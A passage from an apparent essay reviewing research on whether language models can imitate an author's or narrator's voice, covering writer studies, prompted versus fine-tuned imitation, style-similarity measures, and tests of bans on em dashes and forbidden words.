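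The study dates from 2024 or earlier, but *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from writers about a newer model. Fabula is a Google DeepMind app that plans stories as scenes and beats and writes the script. Its developers interviewed 18 experts for an hour each and held three-hour sessions with 25 writers, many from theatre. In the first 90 minutes, the writers heard an introduction and tried the app. They then filled in a survey and discussed the app, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash at the time.

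One writer couldn't get a model to write an evil mother. Another wanted a sassy older woman, like the Central Asian women they knew, but kept getting a bland one. A model that avoids giving offence may also make the unsentimental narrator nicer about his brother.

Requests for famous styles mostly failed too. Writers said they couldn't get the style of Bertolt Brecht or the film director David Cronenberg, and one said that with Harold Pinter "nothing even started". An attempt at Samuel Beckett worked slightly better, but the script explained too much. These writers seem to have asked for the styles by name, as Marche did with Chandler, so their failures aren't evidence against giving the model samples. A freestyle rapper who first gave the model a lot of their own material found most of the output inspiring. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the case for samples.

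Several participants thought the prose was generic. Others liked its mainstream quality, and one compared the app to a collaborator who was "much more commercially minded". A mainstream style could help with a television script, but it is a problem for a writer trying to sound like Pinter.

### What writers asked Fabula's developers for

Most of the requests were for more control over the process. Writers wanted to lock parts of the story, insert a scene, or add a character without changing the rest of the plot. One complained that when asked to rewrite something, the app would "rewrite the whole structure", which is a severe side effect in Chang and colleagues' sense. Some missed the fluidity of a chatbot. The developers added locks, buttons for inserting and deleting scenes, and a chat window. They also added settings for stage plays and novels, because the app kept reverting to screenplay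 format.

These features should make the app less annoying, but locking a plot point won't keep a narrator's voice consistent. A few requests were more closely related to voice, including one for an "absurdity dial". The app's developers, Mirowski and colleagues, improved it with an automatic rater that may have worked against such requests. The rater scored stories against 63 guidelines, drawn largely from books on the craft of fiction. The guidelines fall under character, plot, conflict, theme, setting and audience engagement, with no heading for voice. The researchers acknowledge that a rater designed to reduce inconsistencies might also filter out the absurdities that experienced writers value.

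### What the interviews leave out

None of the studies so far compared the model's output with a sample of the voice the writer wanted. To do that, researchers would have to save each unedited output with its prompt and have someone other than the writer judge the match. The studies mostly report writers' impressions of text they had already started to select and edit.

Most of the sessions were also too short to test whether a voice lasts. Fifteen minutes with GPT-3.5 produces a few paragraphs, and even three days with TombWriter is far less time than it takes to write a novel. The playwrights had seven months, but their interviews don't measure drift.

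Another problem is that the researchers in three of these studies built the tools themselves. Fabula and TombWriter add their own prompts between the writer and the model, so when Fabula fails at Pinter, the cause could be Gemini or Fabula's planning instructions. A novelist typing directly into a chat window might do better. As with the authors' own accounts, writers who gave up are probably missing, because Guo and colleagues recruited only people who already used AI.

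### Can people edit a draft into their own style?

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) did compare the texts. They recruited 100 people online and analysed the results of 81, leaving out those who never edited a draft or didn't finish. Each participant chose six of eight kinds of personal writing, such as wedding vows and apology letters, and listed invented details for each. Participants wrote two of the six pieces alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the details into a draft of about 150 words, and the participant spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

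The prompt specified no style and included no samples, so the experiment tests how well people can repair the model's default voice by hand.

To measure style, the researchers used LUAR, a model that converts texts into lists of numbers so that texts by the same author end up close together. Two texts with a similarity score near 1 are very alike. The researchers tested the measure on the participants' unassisted writing by using it to pick out the text by the same author from 81 candidates. It ranked the right text first 45 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for random guessing.

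Editing helped, but not enough. The following averages are estimates for the tasks where participants said personal style mattered most:

| Similarity of the draft to | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| the participant's unassisted writing | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| model-written text | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Across all tasks, the two shifts were moderate, at about 0.55 and 0.41 standard deviations. The edited texts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to the model's style than to the participant's.

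People's edits moved a text toward their own style more than toward other participants' styles. But people tended to leave the same things unchanged, so a person's edited text resembled other people's edited texts more than it resembled that person's unassisted writing.

These figures probably understate how well the editors did. Model-written texts are very alike, so a text that began as one will score as similar to the others. One person's apology and wedding vows may differ a lot, even if that person wrote both without help. Baumler and colleagues accept that comparing texts from different tasks may have led them to underestimate how closely the edited texts matched the editors' own writing.

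LUAR's similarity scores also reflect habits that few people would call voice in a novel. One participant added two lines that contained a typo and had no space after two of the commas, a habit also present in their unassisted writing. Similarity to that writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80, then fell to 0.70 when the researchers corrected the slips.

Despite the gap, participants on average rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. Their ratings correlated only weakly with measured similarity (r = 0.244). Afterwards, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a model's draft in future when personal style mattered, and 20 preferred to write alone.

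Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may miss features of the model's style, or the measure may pick up features that people don't care about. There is some evidence for both. Participants removed 23 percent of the drafts' 254 em dashes and used five times as many contractions, but they rarely removed less well-known signs of the model's style. "Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts, and participants removed each of them only twice. In support of the second explanation, LUAR can respond to details such as comma spacing, which a writer can reasonably ignore.

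Across the study, texts with more changed characters also tended to move further toward the editor's style. One participant changed about 9 percent of the words in some wedding vows, and the result was slightly less like their own writing than the draft. Another changed about a third of an apology, adding British spellings and an admission about "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant", and its similarity to their own writing rose by 0.20.

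A novelist should be better at this kind of editing than people recruited online to write vows for invented weddings, and she would spend more than a few minutes on a page. But she would have to keep it up for 100,000 words, and she would be editing toward her narrator's voice, which may be harder to recognise than her own. Her feeling that an edited chapter sounds right is weak evidence that the model's habits are gone, so getting the voice right in the prompt is worth trying even if she plans to edit everything. Baumler and colleagues' study can't show how much that would help, because every draft came from the same kind of plain prompt. They also didn't ask readers whether they noticed what the editors had missed.

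## Experiments comparing prompted imitation with human and fine-tuned writing

Researchers can test a style prompt more directly by asking a model to write like a particular author and having readers compare the result with the author's own prose. It helps to have skilled people attempt the same task, because a model that falls short of Marilynne Robinson might still imitate her better than most novelists would. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran this kind of experiment using the styles of 50 authors, and also tested whether fine-tuning a model on an author's books works better than prompting.

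### Fifty authors, one prompt each

Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose the authors, who range from Ernest Hemingway and Virginia Woolf to Han Kang and Junot Díaz. For each author they prepared a prompt containing 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of one further passage. The task was to write that passage from its summary in up to 450 words. This is a much better prompt than Marche's bare request for Chandler because it supplies samples, a description of the style, and the events of the passage, so the imitator only has to work out the prose.

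Twenty-eight writers did the task by hand. Nearly all were taking or had finished a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree in creative writing. They earned $75 per excerpt, had no time limit, and chose which authors to imitate. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one draft per author from the same prompts.

For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers picked 30 of the authors, all living, and bought their books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. For each author, they then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the passages. They excluded from the training data the passage that the model would later have to write. Each of the 30 copies then produced one excerpt.

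Readers compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's real passage and picked the excerpt closer to it. When judging quality, they saw only the two excerpts. The 28 writers were the trained readers, though they never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online were the general readers. Together the two groups made 10,920 judgments.

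### How often readers chose the AI text

With prompting, the trained readers' odds ratios were 0.16 for style and 0.13 for quality. After fine-tuning, they were 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality. The ratio is the odds that readers pick the AI text divided by the odds that they pick the human text, so it looks more extreme than the difference in how often they picked each.

Suppose readers pick the AI text in a share p of trials. Its odds are p/(1 − p), the human text's odds are (1 − p)/p, and dividing the first by the second gives (p/(1 − p))². The square root of 8.16 is about 2.86, so readers picked the AI text 2.86 times for every time they picked the human one, or in about 74 percent of trials. The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, which works out at about 29 percent. Here are all eight results, with the share of trials that went to the AI text in brackets:

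| | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The prompted models clearly lost to trained human imitators, but they won more than a quarter of the time. Trained readers preferred the fine-tuned models on quality by a fairly narrow margin. The 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to winning about 52 to 63 percent of trials.

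Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report results that look worse for prompting. Trained readers preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of the quality comparisons and 72.0 percent of the style comparisons. The study used the majority vote of three readers for each pair, which tends to enlarge a lead because a two-to-one split counts as a full win.

A passage from Colson Whitehead's *The Underground Railroad* shows what the trained readers may have been reacting to. It opens with "Valentine farm is a delusion." Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned this into "a delusion wrapped in prettier lies", and GPT-4o added "a sweet lie whispered against the gales of history". The fine-tuned model wrote "Valentine Farm is a delusion." One of the human imitators wrote the same sentence, so it probably came from the summary, which the prompted models also had but embellished.

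This should worry the novelist with the unsentimental narrator. If she asks for a sentence like "They buried my brother on Thursday", the model could add a simile about the weather.

### Why general readers disagreed with trained ones

General readers picked the prompted text about half the time on style and slightly more than half on quality. These results could be taken to mean that prompting is good enough for general readers and fails only for people with creative-writing degrees.

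The style result doesn't support this very well, because general readers hardly agreed. Their agreement on style in the prompted texts was 0.10 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Trained readers' agreement was 0.58. A split of 51 to 49 could mean that the two imitations were equally close to the original, or that many general readers couldn't tell which was closer.

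The quality result is harder to dismiss because the preference for AI writing, though small, was statistically clear. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared unlabelled human and AI passages and 54 percent preferred the AI ones. These preferences don't show whether readers recognised a voice in the passages.

Readers also had to explain their choices, and their explanations suggest that general and trained readers wanted different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers tended to reward writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were so "unbearably long". Trained readers wrote more about the narrator's perspective and how particular images or sentence structures affected it.

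If readers prefer text that is easy to read, they may give a distinctive voice lower quality ratings. A narrator who refuses to explain himself is harder to follow, and a version of him that explains everything may well flow better. Trained readers can also mistake ease for quality. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the writers which texts were AI-generated, one worried about having picked "the easier as opposed to the more unique".

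The trained readers' style judgments are therefore the most useful of the eight results for the question of voice. The readers compared each imitation with the real passage and agreed with one another reasonably well. However, the people judging the human imitations had written the other human imitations, and writers from similar programmes may share tastes that have little to do with Colson Whitehead.

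### Detectors and clichés

The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts and one of the 30 fine-tuned ones (3 percent). A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91 percent of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither flagged any of the human excerpts.

Even with 20 passages of Woolf or Díaz in the prompt, nearly all the output still showed signs of the default voice, but fine-tuning mostly removed them. This contrast resembles the one Anand and colleagues found between post-trained and base models.

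Among the prompted texts, the odds that a trained reader would choose an excerpt for style were lower by a factor of 6.3 at the highest Pangram score than at the lowest. The readers never saw these scores, so they must have disliked something in the prose that the detector was also picking up.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether clichés explained the link between detector scores and trained readers' choices. They asked Claude Opus 4.1 to list the clichés in each excerpt. Two of the researchers reviewed the lists separately, and the team counted only the expressions both accepted. Cliché density accounted for 16.4 percent of the link. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

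So clichés matter, but the three stylistic features in the analysis together accounted for only 25.4 percent of the link. Even if the model fully obeyed a novelist's ban on clichés, the ban might therefore remove only a small part of what trained readers dislike. The analysis is correlational, so it doesn't show how readers would have responded to the same excerpts without the clichés.

The researchers' examples suggest that prompted imitations may also fail in ways that a list of clichés doesn't cover. Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz was oddly poetic, although Díaz is known for mixing Spanish, English and slang. GPT-4o was too polite for Tony Tulathimutte, whose narrators can be crude. After fine-tuning, the models used the slang and the crudeness.

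### What the fine-tuning result depends on

With both groups of readers pooled, the fine-tuned models won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors and more than half of the quality comparisons for 28.

More training text did not reliably produce better imitations, even though the researchers could use 22 books by Haruki Murakami and only two by Tulathimutte. Fine-tuning may mainly remove the model's default voice, letting it use what it has already learned about an author. If so, relatively little text might be enough, and a better prompt might also draw on that earlier learning. Alternatively, two whole books may already contain nearly everything the model needs to learn about a voice. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

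It also isn't a clean comparison of prompting with fine-tuning:

- Readers never compared a fine-tuned excerpt with a prompted one. Both kinds competed only with human writing.
- The prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o and covered 30.
- The fine-tuned drafts got a second pass. GPT-4o corrected their grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies, and the researchers generated a new draft when one left out part of the summary. They describe no such clean-up for the prompted drafts.
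- Fine-tuning used far more of each author's text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon put the difference at 583 times as many tokens, on average.

The clean-up probably helped the fine-tuned texts more on quality than on style, since correcting grammar doesn't make a text sound like Díaz. I would be surprised if these differences explained the swing from 29 to 74 percent on style, but they make its exact size hard to interpret.

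Fine-tuning a model for one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for the same number of words. This comparison favors the models because it omits the work of turning separate excerpts into a book, which took up most of Craft and Kuzuryu's time.

The bigger obstacle for many novelists is the lack of suitable training text. These authors had already published at least two books in the voice the model was supposed to learn. A first-time novelist has no such books, and an experienced one may want a narrator who sounds nothing like those in their earlier work.

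### Imitating people who aren't famous

A model's training data probably includes a lot of writing by and about Hemingway, but all its information about the voice of an unpublished novelist's narrator has to come from the context window.

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested prompted imitation using emails, blog posts, forum posts or news articles by 400 ordinary people. They gave six models five random samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and asked for a new version of that text. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Four of them also did the task with only the summary.

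Instead of asking readers, the researchers trained classifiers on the people's real writing. One kind of classifier guessed who had written a text, and scored a success if the right person was among its top five guesses. These are the results for GPT-4o, next to the results for the people's real texts:

| Genre | No samples | Five samples | Real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 84% | 87% | 95% |
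| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 27% | 90% |
| Blog posts | 17% | 39% | 96% |

Samples helped in every genre, but the model remained far from the target in blogs and forums, where people write most informally. The high score for news overstates the model's skill at imitation, since GPT-4o got 84 percent without seeing any of the journalist's prose. This was probably because journalists cover different subjects and the summary revealed the subject.

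A second kind of classifier judged whether the imitation and the real text came from the same person. With five samples, the six models passed this test at least 94 percent of the time in news and email, between 50 and 66 percent in forums, and only 17 to 21 percent in blogs. A chatty first-person narrator sounds more like a blog than a news report, so the blog results may be the most relevant to fiction.

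The researchers then tried to improve the samples, using three of the models. Their results are awkward for several sensible ideas:

- Giving the models up to ten samples instead of two barely changed any of the measures.
- Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the classifiers' results worse. The right person was in the top five for 36 percent of emails, down from 69 percent with random samples, and for 22 percent of blog posts, down from 44 percent.
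- Choosing samples of about the same length as the new text left the top-five scores almost unchanged. On a separate measure, based on countable features of style, the imitations moved further from their targets.
- Adding the opening of the real text, up to 50 words of it, made GPTZero more likely to take the continuation for human writing. In blogs, the share that passed rose from 9 to 22 percent. But the top-five scores fell in three of the four genres.

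The result about topics matters for Craft's library, which finds the passages closest in meaning to the scene he is planning. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show too little of a person's range. There is some reason to doubt this, because the measure based on countable features hardly changed when the topics matched. Still, a novelist planning a second funeral scene should probably also include a sample on a different topic, such as her narrator buying a car.

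No people judged these imitations, and a classifier can respond to things that a reader would never notice. The texts were only a few hundred words long, and none of the four genres was fiction. The experiment is better evidence about which samples to choose than about how convincing the imitations would be to a reader.

### Detailed prompts for GPT-5

In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) used a newer model and much longer texts. He had GPT-5 write opening chapters of novels and compared them with published fiction, including 258 novels that had won or been shortlisted for major literary prizes. He wanted the chapters to vary as real fiction does rather than match any one author.

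The basic prompt asked for the first chapter of a literary, science fiction or mystery novel. The detailed prompt told GPT-5 to act as an expert novelist, to plan the story and characters before writing, and to aim for work that might compete for a prize. It also gave the model an invented biography of about 100 words, which resembled a real author's without naming them. The biography based on Ian McEwan described a writer born in Portsmouth in 1950, brought up abroad in a military family, and known from the mid-1970s for psychologically intense short stories.

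To compare the chapters with real novels, Wilkens used a similarity measure like the one in Baumler and colleagues' study, except that it responds to content and form as well as style:

| Average similarity to human novels | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt | Other human novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-listed fiction | 0.525 | 0.541 | 0.635 |
| Science fiction | 0.511 | 0.554 | 0.653 |
| Mystery | 0.486 | 0.564 | 0.647 |

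The detailed prompts brought the chapters closer to human fiction in all three genres. With the similarity between human novels as the target, the prompts closed almost half of the gap in mystery, about 30 percent in science fiction, and only about 15 percent in prize-listed fiction, where a distinctive voice probably matters most.

The detailed prompts also made the chapters less like one another. GPT-5's literary chapters had a similarity score of 0.682 under the basic prompt, above the 0.635 for prize-listed novels, and the detailed prompt lowered it to 0.580. This is good evidence that a prompt can move a model away from its default, though that is easier than getting it to write in a particular voice.

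It's unclear which part of the detailed prompt was responsible for its effect, because Wilkens didn't test the parts separately. The biographies had some effect, since chapters that shared one had an average similarity of 0.71. But they could have mostly changed the subject matter. For example, a model told that it grew up in a military family may write about soldiers in the same prose it would use for any other subject.

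Other instructions had less effect. Asking GPT-5 to write as if in a particular year between 2005 and 2016 made no measurable difference, although prize-listed fiction hardly changed over that period, so there was little for the model to imitate. The chapters also averaged about 10,500 words, although the prompt asked for about 5,000.

The chapters' word choice still differed from that of prize-listed novels. "Not" was the word that most strongly marked GPT-5's prose, which fits Craft's complaint about Claude. GPT-5 also used more present tense and more explicit connectives such as "because" and "if", while human novelists used colloquial words such as "just" and "ain't" more often. The extra uses of "because" are a problem for a narrator who never explains himself, since that word spoiled his account of feeding the dogs.

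### Does this show that prompting can't do it?

The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is the strongest evidence here against prompting. It used good prompts, qualified judges and real authors to imitate, and the human imitators did better than the models. Both worked from the same prompts, so the prompts must have contained a good deal of useful information that the models didn't use. The writers had probably read the authors they chose, which gave them an advantage, but the models' pre-training data very likely included the same authors.

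These results fall well short of showing that prompting can't set a voice. All three models date from 2024 and have since been superseded several times. The researchers also tried Meta's Llama 3.1 but left it out because it was bad at following such long instructions, so the ability to use a long prompt was still a limitation at the time. A 2026 model given the same prompt might do better, or it might have a default voice that is harder to change. Wilkens's GPT-5 results can't settle this, because his study had no target author and no readers.

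The models also wrote a single draft, while the human writers could revise for as long as they liked. Few writers who use these tools would stop at one draft. Craft and Marche didn't, and picking the best of several attempts also helped in Chang and colleagues' experiments. A fairer test would let the model revise against the samples and let a writer choose among several drafts, although the result would then partly reflect the writer's taste.

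A prompted model could also be given all the text that the fine-tuned one learned from, since an author's two novels would fit comfortably in a current context window. Wang and colleagues found that ten samples work about as well as two, which is a reason to expect little improvement. But their samples were blog posts, and ten of those are much less text than two novels, so the experiment is still worth trying.

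The samples may not have been ideal. They came from across each author's career, and those for Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie mixed fiction with essays. That range makes sense for imitating an author in general, but a novelist wants the voice of one narrator. Twenty passages in that voice alone would be a narrower target, and possibly an easier one.

Some of the limitations made the task easier for the models than long creative work would be. The excerpts were only 450 words, a length at which a voice is easier to hold, and these models still couldn't reliably do it. They also worked from summaries that specified the content sentence by sentence, in more detail than most chapter plans would.

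I think the evidence shows that a single prompted draft from a 2024 model usually sounded less like the author than a good human imitation did. I wouldn't extend this finding to other models or methods.

### What other methods add and cost

Other ways to change a model than fine-tuning it on an author's books include altering its sampling and training it against stock phrases, which target particular habits rather than a whole voice. Editing the output by hand requires no access to the model, but the text that Baumler and colleagues' participants edited was still far from their own style.

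In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy. They built an automatic scorer to measure how closely a text resembles an author's prose. They then had a model write many stories and adjusted its weights to favour those that scored well, with some credit for content, length and a proper ending.

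On a scale where two real passages by the same author score about 1, the model trained on Twain scored 0.96. The best prompted model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, is about 15 times larger but scored 0.66, or 0.73 with samples in the prompt. For Dickens, the trained model scored 0.81 and GPT-oss-120B scored 0.37, or 0.41 with samples.

These gaps exaggerate the benefit, because the judge that graded the stories had also trained the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may still respond partly to vocabulary and subject matter, and they report no evaluation by human readers. Each author needed a separate training run on a machine with four high-end graphics processors. The stories were only 1,200 to 1,500 words long, and the researchers warn that training on just 50 plots can encourage repetition, such as similar openings.

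Editing a model's activations can produce kinds of prose that prompting may not. In *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, Vechtomova, French and colleagues wanted stories that make ordinary things seem strange, in the manner of the film directors Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch. They took pairs of plain and strange passages, calculated the average difference between the activations the two kinds produced in Llama 3.1 8B, and added that difference to the model's activations as it wrote.

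When prompted for experimental prose, the unedited model used familiar devices such as ellipses, sentence fragments and lower-case letters. The edited model wrote complete, simple sentences that contradicted each other: "The bus was late. The bus was early. The bus was now." Six readers, who didn't know which method had produced which story, picked the edited version as the stranger one in 16 of 24 comparisons. That is too few readers to establish much, but their comments showed the same difference, describing strange events in the edited stories and strange formatting in the prompted ones.

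A single edit only made the prose more literary at moderate strength, and at high strength the stories stopped making sense. The researchers got both strangeness and coherence by making two different edits at neighbouring layers of the network, but some settings still produced repetition such as "The sound of the sound of the sound".

They also had to fade the edits out over the first 200 tokens of each 400-token passage, because keeping them at constant strength made the text collapse into repetition. A novelist with access to such a model would still need to sustain her narrator's voice for a whole book.

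## Tests of whether models obey single style instructions

The imitation experiments asked for a whole voice, so when a text failed, it was hard to tell which part of the prompt the model hadn't followed. Tests of single instructions are narrower but easier to interpret. If the novelist writes "do not use em dashes", anyone can count the em dashes in the next chapter. Removing them won't make her narrator unsentimental, but a model that can't leave out a punctuation mark when told to seems unlikely to follow a harder instruction such as "never explain what he feels".

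### Banning the em dash

For *The Last Fingerprint*, E. M. Freeburg had twelve models from five companies write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, about 240,000 words in all. Each model wrote with no style instruction, and again with an instruction to avoid markdown, the plain-text codes that chat applications turn into headings, lists and bold type. Four of the models then took a test with a third prompt, which added "Do not use em dashes." These are the em dashes per 1,000 words:

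| Model | No style instruction | Markdown banned | Markdown and em dashes banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |

When explicitly told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used a third as many as before, a rate that would put nearly 400 in a 100,000-word novel. Claude Opus 4.6 used none. It had already almost stopped using them when told only to avoid markdown, although that instruction doesn't mention em dashes. A novelist who banned headings would therefore have changed her narrator's punctuation without knowing it. GPT-5.4 also used none after the explicit ban, but this is less impressive because it had used so few to begin with.

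Freeburg also asked for 5,000-word essays on three topics. GPT-4.1 used 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words without instructions and 6.97 under the explicit ban, so the ban removed about half of them instead of two-thirds. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 12.91 to zero under either ban. The GPT-4.1 figure comes from only 9,331 words, because the essays averaged about 3,100 words instead of 5,000, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, the ban works less well in longer pieces, which would be a problem for anyone writing a novel.

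These counts measure how well models obeyed the instruction, but not how many em dashes are too many. Freeburg found between 0.33 and 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words in eight published human essays, with an average of 3.23. So even the essays in which GPT-4.1 disobeyed the instruction were close to the human average.

OpenAI has acknowledged the problem. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* quotes a post from 14 November 2025 by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. He wrote that if users ban em dashes in their custom instructions, which ChatGPT reads in every conversation, "it finally does what it's supposed to do". heise online's *Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT is now "better at not using em dashes", which is a weaker claim than Altman's. Neither post is a test, but GPT-5.4's results a few months later are consistent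 with both. The instruction was just as clear before Altman's post, so it presumably began to work because OpenAI changed the model.

### Why models have the habit

Freeburg's theory is that models use em dashes in prose because of the markdown in their training data. Models learn from a lot of text from sites such as GitHub, where hyphens and rows of hyphens separate items and sections. On this account, a model picks up a general habit of marking boundaries with dashes, which post-training then strengthens or weakens. An instruction to avoid markdown removes the headings and lists, but the em dash remains because it is also ordinary punctuation.

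The counts don't establish this. The em dash isn't a markdown symbol, and Meta's Llama models used none, though they presumably learned from similar text. Freeburg attributes high rates to post-training that amplified the habit and low rates to post-training that suppressed it, so the theory fits either result. *The Last Fingerprint* concedes that this makes the theory hard to test, and suggests looking at a model trained on text with very little markdown.

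Models may overuse em dashes for several reasons. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has suggested that they picked up the habit from digitised nineteenth-century books, which are full of em dashes. The people who rate answers during post-training may also prefer prose that sounds educated. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, mentions heavily edited professional prose in the training data and training that rewards setting ideas apart clearly. All of these could contribute, and a novelist can't change any of them.

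### What newer models still overuse

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested eighteen more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The models wrote emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages for 112 tasks, up to ten times each. They averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, depending on the model. Human rates ranged from zero in old emails and tweets to 0.041 in chat messages.

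Those human rates are far below the average of 3.23 in Freeburg's essays. This is probably because people rarely type the character in an email, while published essays go through editors and typesetters. Novels would be a better comparison for a novelist's chapters.

In SlopBench, most of the other well-known signs of machine prose had faded. The median model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did, and the same was true of "not X but Y" constructions, except in essays. A banned-word list copied from an old blog post may therefore forbid words that current models no longer overuse. SlopBench contains no fiction, though, so its results don't contradict Craft's complaint about "Not a request".

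The models also repeated themselves across attempts. The median model began a little over half of its ten attempts at a task with the same five words, judging by the scores Roongta and colleagues report. Mistral Large did so in about 92 percent of its attempts. Many of these openings were email greetings, but removing greetings and headings lowered the scores only slightly. A novelist who asks for ten versions of a chapter opening may therefore get fewer distinct versions than she expects.

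SlopBench measures models' habits, but not whether models obey instructions to avoid them. All three researchers are affiliated with a company that sells an AI email client, which they disclose as a competing interest.

### Naming the forbidden word

A ban has to mention the thing it bans, and many users suspect that this puts the idea into the model's head. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model:

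1. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious single-word answer. They included facts ("The capital of France is ___"), idioms ("Spill the ___") and surreal sentences.
2. For each prompt, Rana measured how likely the model was to give that word when nothing forbade it. The paper calls this probability semantic pressure, or P₀.
3. Rana added an instruction not to use the word and had the model answer 16 times, which gave 40,000 answers.
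4. A program counted the answers that contained the word anyway.

More exactly, P₀ is the sum of P(v) × P(end | v) over the ways v of writing the word, such as with and without a capital. P(v) is the probability that the answer begins with that form, and P(end | v) is the probability that the word stops there, so that "Parisian" isn't counted as "Paris".

The model broke the ban in 5 percent of answers when P₀ was below 0.2, and in 44 percent when it was 0.8 or more. Rana fitted this curve to the results, where p is the probability of a breach:

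p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The more likely the model is to use a word when it isn't banned, the more often it uses the word despite a ban. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts varied widely around it.

Rana then measured the word's probability again with the ban in place, and counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer broke the ban. Naming the word had raised its probability in 27 percent of the failures and 13 percent of the successes. The suspicion is therefore partly right, but in most failures the ban lowered the word's probability too little or barely changed it.

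When a ban failed on a word that the model would rarely have used, it typically made the word more likely. Among prompts with P₀ below 0.2, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.02 on average in the 942 successes and raised it by 0.41 in the 62 failures. Weighted by the number of prompts, these effects roughly cancel out, so banning unlikely words had little net effect for this model. This is a reason not to add precautionary bans to a style guide.

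Rana also found that successes and failures differed inside the network only in the last six of its 28 layers. In those layers, the components that process each position separately made the forbidden word more likely, while those that bring in information from the rest of the prompt made it less likely. In failures, the first effect was stronger and the second weaker. When Rana replaced activations in late layers with ones from a run without the ban, the word became more likely in successes and less likely in failures, so these layers carry the instruction's effect. The amount of attention the model gave the forbidden word did not affect whether it obeyed.

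### From one answer to a chapter

Suppose the novelist bans "devastated", and a chapter has twenty places where the model would otherwise use the word with a probability of 0.1. With the ban, the curve gives a probability of σ(−2.95 + 0.276) = σ(−2.674), or about 0.0645, at each place. If the places are independent, the chance that the word appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0645)²⁰, or about 74 percent, compared with 88 percent without the ban.

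This illustrates how small risks add up, but it doesn't predict what would happen in a real chapter. Rana's model had to answer in one word with the obvious word forbidden, while a novelist's model can avoid a forbidden word by writing a different sentence. Rana's model is also much smaller than the ones most authors use. The occasions in a chapter aren't independent either, because once "devastated" has appeared, carry-over could make it more likely to appear again.

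Even small models follow instructions better when they have room to rephrase. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on Taboo in Italian. They had to describe a word in at most 30 words without using the five words most useful for describing it, or any words related to those five. Gemma 3 4B, which is smaller than Rana's model, produced valid descriptions 34 percent of the time when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words and 91 percent of the time when it did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so 97 percent of the time when it could reason in writing before answering, and 72 percent when it couldn't.

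Writing fiction is more like playing Taboo than filling in a blank, so these results are encouraging. They also suggest that an author should leave a model's reasoning on. But even in the best result, the model broke the rule in about one description out of 40, and each description was shorter than most paragraphs.

### Blocking phrases during generation

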